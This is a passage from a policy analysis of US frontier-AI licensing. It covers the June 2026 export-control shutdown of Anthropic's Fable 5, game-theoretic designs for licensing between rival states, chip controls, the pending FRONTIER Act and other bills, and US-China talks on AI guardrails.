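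Security licensing can also fail to prevent misuse at home. An American criminal could do as much damage with a model as a foreign criminal, but an order based on nationality would not restrict the American's access. The June order cut off American users too, but only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

A safety licence, conversely, can miss threats to national security. A model might pass every test for accidents and loss of control and still help a foreign army plan cyberattacks, because it does exactly what its user wants. A regulator that looks only at the model's behaviour would have no reason to refuse it. Such a regulator also would not stop a Chinese company from using thousands of accounts to distil the model after release. Requiring protection against theft would not prevent this, because the company can distil the model through paid access without stealing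 it.

A government could have one agency test how a model behaves and another decide which foreign users need a licence. Either agency could then delay the developer, so officials would need to run both reviews at the same time to limit the wait.

### The defence of the June order

Officials argued that they had little choice. One told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. David Sacks said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, whereas an ordinary rule requires public notice and comment. If officials believed that a widely available model could help someone attack American infrastructure, waiting months for a rule would have been hard to defend.

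Even critics accept much of this. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. De Mooy considers it reasonable in principle to review a model's security before release. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

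The evidence is weak, since the government disclosed no specific threat and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. Urgency on 12 June also doesn't explain why the government had still published no reasons when it lifted the controls 18 days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article by a supporter of AI oversight, objects that export control was the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available.

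Officials lacked a suitable statute partly because supporters of the race argument had spent years opposing laws that would let an agency hold back a dangerous model. When officials decided they had found such a model, they had export powers but no law designed for the job. This may also explain why they responded to a worry about cyberattacks with a rule based on nationality. Export law reaches foreigners, so officials had to describe the danger as foreign, whatever they thought about American users. The order is therefore weaker evidence of rivalry with China than the Diffusion rule, which sorted countries by the risk they posed.

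The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the June order disclaims licensing but sets up a government benchmark for dangerous models, which a mandatory system would need. A later Congress could use that benchmark in a safety law, though as the order describes it, it measures only cyber abilities.

### Arbitrary power and lost customers

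Discretion without published rules invites favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but keeps it from the Democrats, or who delays one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but secrecy would make either hard to detect. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that because all software has weaknesses that need repair, a government that can shut down a model over one of them has a reason to shut down any model it chooses.

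Foreign customers cannot plan around such a power. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. He thought such a shutoff would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, adds that the shutdown took tools away from network defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Stratfor also expects the restrictions to help Chinese companies sell their models abroad (*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

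Chinese models were popular by mid-2026. They processed about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. But this growth took about 18 months, so most of it came before the shutdown and had other causes, especially low prices. The OpenRouter figure also measures text rather than spending, which makes cheap models look more commercially important than they are. No published study has measured the effect of the June order by tracking whether foreign customers who had used Fable 5 moved to Chinese suppliers and stayed there.

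Even so, the direction of the effect seems clear. Security licensing can protect America's lead in capability while reducing its share of the world market, and a government in a race may want both the lead and the market share. Sacks's public positions show how hard it is to choose between them. He defended the action against Anthropic, but by the end of June he was publicly recalling that Trump had wanted to win the race by being "pro-export".

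### Weights that nobody can recall

Export controls are least effective for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the weights, people anywhere can copy them, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by training the model further. Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled. A similar order to the developer of an open-weight model would stop new downloads from the developer's site, but people could keep using the copies they already had.

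Both American schemes left out open-weight models. The Diffusion rule excluded published weights, as the LessWrong post *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, and the August framework reportedly exempts open-source models. The second exemption gives developers an odd incentive to publish their weights, because doing so could let them avoid the review, even though it is the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Most leading American companies would not do this, because they earn money by selling access, but a company that is behind has less to lose by publishing.

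An export licence could still apply before publication, when the developer has the only copy. Because a developer can't publish weights on the internet for Americans alone, it would in effect need the licence to release them at home too. One article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would probably stifle innovation in the United States without doing much about foreign risks or domestic misuse. A second warns that shutting down American open-weight development would steer universities, start-ups and governments around the world towards Chinese models. But Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

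American export licences cannot control Chinese open-weight models, so Washington has considered restricting their import. Some officials suggested controls in response to alleged distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after the release of Kimi K3. The industry campaigned against such limits. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that they should not be exempt from rules that reduce risk, because their ordinary use is as dangerous as that of closed models.

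Beijing's proposed export licences for frontier models would limit the same technology from the supply side. In July, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* described China moving to restrict the export of its models just as the United States moved to restrict their entry. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the October proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply, though it has not done so. A European company that switched to a Chinese model to avoid being cut off by the United States may find that later versions depend on a Chinese licence, though it can keep using the weights it already has.

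### Three reforms from the Atlantic Council

The Atlantic Council article accepts that the government sometimes needs to restrict a model and proposes three changes to how it does so.

1. The Commerce Department should publish its criteria, and Congress should then make them law. They would define which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.
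2. Congress should divide the work between agencies. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would carry out reviews. BIS could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, and the government's cyber-defence agency would supply information about threats.
3. Before suspending a widely used model, the government should have to write down its finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive this within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

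In June, Congress would have seen the evidence within two days, and Anthropic could have contested a written finding instead of negotiating in private. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown, but it would have reduced the pressure on Anthropic to accept the government's terms.

Requiring "ongoing" harm seems too strict. Licences are meant to prevent harm, and officials who learn that a model could help someone attack a power grid should not have to wait for the attack. Anthropic said it knew of no harmful result from the weakness in Fable 5, so this standard would probably have ruled out the June order however serious the danger was. Requiring a finding of likely and severe harm instead would let officials act early and still give a court something to review.

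CAISI would also need rebuilding before it could take the lead. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A written finding from such an agency would do little to reassure a company that suspects a political motive.

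The second and third reforms apply only to formal restrictions, so they would not have helped OpenAI in June. The company held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and they never issued an order. Published criteria would have given OpenAI something to cite, but it would still have had to decide whether to refuse a government that had just switched off a competitor's best model.

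## Licensing rules that take rivals into account

Published criteria would matter abroad as well as at home, because a foreign government can't match an American rule that it can't read. A government that wants a licence but fears its rival won't follow can choose from several designs, each of which changes a payoff in the earlier game between two states. In that game, a licence makes a state's developer safe, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize of 100 from a safe one, and an accident lowers each state's payoff by D. With an ordinary licence, a state will license if its rival does once D is above 83, but will license alone only if D is above 190. At D = 100, it will license only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to do the same.

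### Licensing every model sold in the country

A market-access licence covers any model on sale in the country, including foreign ones. A foreign developer that refuses the required tests loses its customers there, so it can't undercut the domestic developers that took the tests. China already licenses public chatbots this way. The European Union's AI Act also applies to foreign developers that sell there, though it is not a licensing law.

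Suppose each state's home market accounts for 20 of the prize's 100 points, and that a foreign developer would give up a market rather than make its model safe. A state that licenses alone now keeps its 20 points, because nobody may sell the unsafe foreign model there, and its rival competes for the other 80.

| Points a state's licence protects at home | Matches the rival's licence when D is above | Licenses alone when D is above |
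|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 190 |
| 10 | 60 | 143 |
| 20 | 37 | 95 |

If the rule protects 20 points, a state that would lose 100 in a disaster adopts licensing regardless of what its rival does. But the rule protects only sales. A lead in military AI doesn't depend on access to customers, so a government that values the race mainly for military reasons gains little from the rule.

Open weights weaken the rule further, because a regulator can stop American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed Chinese model but can't easily stop someone from running a downloaded copy. Businesses would probably obey the rule, but criminals would not. The rival may also see the licence as protectionism and shut out the first country's models in return. The example leaves out the sales developers would lose if that happened.

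### A deadline for the regulator

A fixed deadline makes the licence less of a handicap. The game assumes that a safe developer always loses to an unsafe one, but a developer that waits only two weeks might still win. A 10 percent chance of winning would be worth 10 points to its state and would lower the thresholds to 60 and 143, the same as when a market-access licence protects 10 points.

This helps a country that is clearly ahead much more than one that is level with its rival or behind. Its effect also depends on what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If silence counts as approval, an agency with too few testers will clear models it hasn't examined, and if it counts as refusal, the deadline doesn't protect developers from a slow agency. Officials can also stretch a deadline by asking for more data and restarting the clock. Congress would have to pay for enough testers and limit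 the reasons for an extension, or a 30-day review could last for months.

### Recognising another country's licence

A developer that sells in two countries may need a licence in each. If each licence costs 5, joint licensing is worth 40 to each state instead of 45. At D = 100, a state also gets 40 by refusing to license while its rival does, so it no longer gains by licensing too. Mutual recognition restores the 5 points by letting one set of tests count in both countries. American and European aviation regulators already accept much of each other's certification work.

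Mutual recognition requires each regulator to trust the other's tests, so it would probably begin between allies. It would save their developers money but do little to reduce competition with China.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a state's rules and enforcement met minimum standards, and leave the state to regulate its own companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. The proposal draws on civil aviation, where states can restrict airlines from a country whose safety supervision fails international standards.

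In the game, certification lowers a state's payoff from refusing to license. Suppose exclusion reduces an uncertified state's payoff by 10 points whatever its rival does. At D = 100, the state then licenses if it thinks its rival is at least 38 percent likely to license, compared with 79 percent without the penalty. If the penalty is more than 19 points, the state licenses even when it is sure its rival won't.

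These results depend on other countries taking part. If only the rival imposes the 10-point penalty, and only once it has a licence of its own, the required likelihood falls only to 56 percent. Other countries may be reluctant to join because they would have to be willing to ban American or Chinese products, and many depend on both. Certification also covers only civilian AI, and a certified government could still enforce the rules leniently for a company it favours.

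### Duties that start or stop with the rival's

A trigger clause makes one country's rule depend on another's conduct. For example, an American law could impose a 30-day review requirement that takes effect when China adopts an equivalent one and ends if China drops it.

At D = 100, a state that licenses alone gets −35, while each state gets −16 if neither licenses. A state with a conditional rule would get −16 when its rival doesn't license, because its duty to license would lapse. The rival also loses the chance to race against a state that is holding back. If both states have conditional rules, the only possible outcomes are joint licensing, worth 45 to each, and no licensing, worth 35 − 0.51D to each. Joint licensing is better at every value of D, including those below 83, where ordinary licences fail.

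In theory this is the best of the designs, but it is difficult to draft. If each country's law takes effect only after the other's does, neither ever will, so the governments would need to agree on a date. They would also have to agree on what counts as an equivalent law. China's current review mostly concerns political content, and an American official who disliked licensing could always find some difference to keep the American duty from taking effect.

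The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 contained a clause of this kind. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches but allowed 16 if another naval power had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its new battleships. The clause protected the signatories from being outgunned but did not preserve the 14-inch limit.

A trigger could also depend on the rival's technology rather than its laws. Suppose the American review shrank from 30 days to 14 whenever a Chinese model came within two points of the best American one on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3's score was uncertain by about 2.5 points in either direction, so measurement error alone could change the length of the review. The rule would also shorten the review when the two countries were nearly level, which is when developers have the most reason to take risks.

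OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025. The Preparedness Framework, its own safety policy, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless competitor could therefore lower standards at other companies, although the policy requires OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly.

### What each side would have to check

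A state could sign a reciprocal agreement and then secretly let its developer skip the tests. Suppose both states have conditional licences, D is 100, and monitoring catches some share of violations early enough for the other state to drop its own rule. A state that expects its rival to cheat then has a reason to cheat too, so each will comply only if it is confident enough that the other will.

| Share of violations caught in time | How likely the rival must be to comply |
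|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 3% |

Even poor monitoring makes a large difference, because a cheater that gets caught loses the benefit of the other side's restraint. But finding a violation a year later would not help much if the cheater had already gained a decisive lead.

A release licence is the easiest kind to verify, because public launches are visible and each government can buy access to the other country's models and test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A government could learn this way that a model on sale was dangerous, but not whether the other government had tested it honestly.

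A training licence is harder to check. Inspectors could use sales records and electricity use to help locate a data centre, but they would have to go inside to learn what was being trained there. Limits on internal use are the hardest to check, because the activity may leave no trace outside the company. Rendall and colleagues add that estimates of what AI can do are often wrong, but that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements.

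Secrecy makes it hard for rival countries to verify each other's licensing reviews. To confirm that a model passed its tests, an inspector needs access to the model, the tests and the developer's security arrangements, all of which a foreign intelligence service would like to have. The United States has made the problem worse by keeping its review framework secret. Chinese officials cannot know how strict an American review is, so they could not tell whether a Chinese review was equivalent. If the United States published the procedure and a summary of each result, Chinese officials would have something to check, and the test questions would stay secret.

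Open weights make one part of verification easier, because anyone can test a published model without asking permission. But inspectors can learn little about a retrained version by testing the original. A small laboratory could also start from published weights and stay below any computation limit that inspectors monitored. A reciprocal rule for open models would therefore have to apply before publication, as an export licence does.

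### Whether chip controls buy time or destroy trust

The United States can impose export controls on chips without China's consent. By limiting China's computing power, it hopes to lengthen its own lead, so that a safety review would carry less risk of losing that lead. In the game, the controls work like a deadline that helps only one side. Suppose they give a licensed American developer a 10 percent chance of beating an unlicensed Chinese one, and nothing else changes. At D = 100, the United States would then choose to license if it thought China at least 64 percent likely to do the same, compared with 79 percent without the controls. Anthropic makes essentially this argument for controls.

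The objection is that the controls, which were meant to let the United States be more cautious, also make China less willing to cooperate. Suppose American officials think the controls cut the chance that China will license from 80 percent to 40 percent. The United States would have licensed without the controls, since 80 percent is above the original threshold of 79, but it won't license with them, since 40 percent is below the new threshold of 64.

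Roussel and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect some loss of cooperation. In it, the harm from losing control must be much greater to make the trailing state pause than to make a state that is well ahead pause. Widening the gap therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even an unfounded fear of a shift in the balance of power can make states quick to strike in a crisis.

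A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that even an operator with the chips already on site may need a licence to start serving such a company. The rule took effect on the last day of a leaders' summit in Shenzhen, where President Trump met Xi Jinping, and a day later Trump announced that the two countries would set joint limits on AI. Tighter controls did not stop the governments from talking. But nothing they have agreed so far would require either side to give up much, so the episode doesn't show whether China would accept inspections while the controls remained.

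Controls may also delay rivals less than their supporters expect. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own. But he thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind. Trump wants to sell China only older chips, but he also said that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

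Congress may tighten the controls on chip exports. According to Kasanmascheff, a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would ban exports to China of some of the most powerful chips, but the version the House passed has no comparable provision. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licences so that it could pass a resolution to block them. A House committee approved the bill 42–2 in January.

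Besides restricting chip sales, the United States could offer to sell more chips to a country that adopted a verified safety licence, which would raise China's payoff from licensing. So far it has not offered its best chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called them "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the September talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

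The argument that chip controls give developers time to be cautious has another gap, because no American law requires developers to use the time that way. They could use all of it to extend their lead. Chip controls are a safety measure only when combined with something like a release review, and most politicians who support the controls have not proposed one.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals for frontier AI were before Congress or in circulation when voters gave Democrats control of both houses in November. Two came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 4 June they released a discussion draft, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarises. After seven weeks of comments, they reworked its commerce provisions into the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced that bill on 23 July. Trahan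 published a revised outline of the bill on 19 November.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

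| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, from developers with over $50 million in annual revenue | Models above the same computation threshold, with the heaviest duties for the biggest spenders | Superintelligence and advanced AI development |
| Stringency | Safety frameworks and outside audits | Safety reports, audits and continuing outside assessment | A ban and a pause |
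| Enforcement | Assessors licensed by the government | Fines and, in the July text, emergency orders to stop a model | A new federal agency |
| Foreign rivals | A federal centre studies their models and safety practices | No reciprocity or trigger clause in the July summary | No such clause in Crowell & Moring's summary |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. This resembles licensing but is registration, because the statement gives the company's offices, main owners and contacts, and the bill contains no explicit power to reject it on safety grounds. Companies would therefore still decide whether to release their models. The organisations that assess the biggest developers would need a licence.

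The commerce secretary could still suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. A provisional order followed immediately by a final one would last 135 days in total, two days longer than the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and Kimi K3. The time limits are much better than the open-ended power the government used in June, but they would not by themselves protect a lead of that size.

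### How the bills treat Chinese developers

The FRONTIER Act applies to any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese developer with American customers, so it is close to a market-access rule. But it would not cover current Chinese competitors, because their largest training runs have used about a fifth of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The July text also lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

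Congress could add a limit on parameters, like the one in Beijing's proposed export licences. It would still have to decide how to punish a company with no American offices or assets, which might ignore a fine of $1 million a day. A ban on hosting unlicensed models would be easier to enforce, since it would apply to American cloud companies.

The November outline lowers the spending that triggers continuing assessment. In July the threshold was more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development costs over three years. The development cost figure is now $5 billion over the same period. Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, so it would probably still not be covered. Covered developers would have assessors on site with access to their staff and unreleased models. If a company failed to fix a persistent problem, the Commerce Department could hold a hearing and then order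 it to act, according to Kasanmascheff.

Rivalry could also influence the assessments. The July text allows a catastrophic risk if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, and doesn't limit which benefits count. An assessor could count staying ahead of China as a benefit, and a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk. Congress could exclude competitive advantage from the calculation or specify how much weight it should have.

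The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) focuses more on foreign rivals. Its federal centre would test their AI systems and assess how their standards and security practices differ from American ones. It would also test models with allies and work with foreign institutions on compatible standards. Officials would need this information to run a trigger clause or recognise a foreign licence, but these provisions do not make any American duty depend on Chinese conduct. The sponsors left the centre's duties out of their July summary of the FRONTIER Act.

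The Sanders and Casar bill is the strictest and, as Crowell & Moring describe it, the most one-sided, since their description includes nothing that would restart American development if China kept going. In the game, a state stops alone only if it thinks a disaster would be extremely damaging. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, which current models already have. The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on how many of the listed abilities a model must have to be covered.

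### After the midterms

None of the three proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan had not released the full text of the revised version as of 29 November.

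Democratic majorities improve the chances of a safety law, but President Trump could veto it. Crowell & Moring see bipartisan interest but think divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain. Among other proposals, they list the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill that Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until guardrails were in place, and would punish employees who deploy "unauthorized systems". If "unauthorized" means without official permission, Khanna's bill would be closer to licensing than anything Obernolte and Trahan have proposed.

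The FRONTIER Act's sponsors do talk about rivals. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte says the bill will keep the United States the global leader in AI, and Representative Erin Houchin calls both innovation and guardrails "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". They respond to competition by keeping the duties light and confining them to a few companies. This limits what the United States would lose if China did nothing, but it gives China no reason to do more.

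### Where the talks with China stand

Any reciprocal rule would have to come out of talks between the United States and China that are still at an early stage. The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments held a new round of talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes that round as their first AI dialogue.

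CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to create a channel for each government to alert the other to serious AI safety incidents. Greer compared the need for it with the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin, and noted that most governments have no AI department for a foreign official to call. Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

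Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the talks closest to licensing. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods to look for dangerous abilities, each government could judge whether the other's review was equivalent to its own. But exchanging methods would not commit either government to delaying a release.

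After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have not yet decided which operations count as major military actions.

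On 20 November Trump went further, telling reporters that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit that week he had declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal between the two governments without an international regulator. That would favour a reciprocal rule over the certification body that Trager and colleagues proposed.

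Trump's tone has changed since September, but there is no text to verify, no agreed test and no deadline. Bessent's exchange of testing methods would be a low-risk first step, because each side could share some tests while keeping its most sensitive ones secret. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
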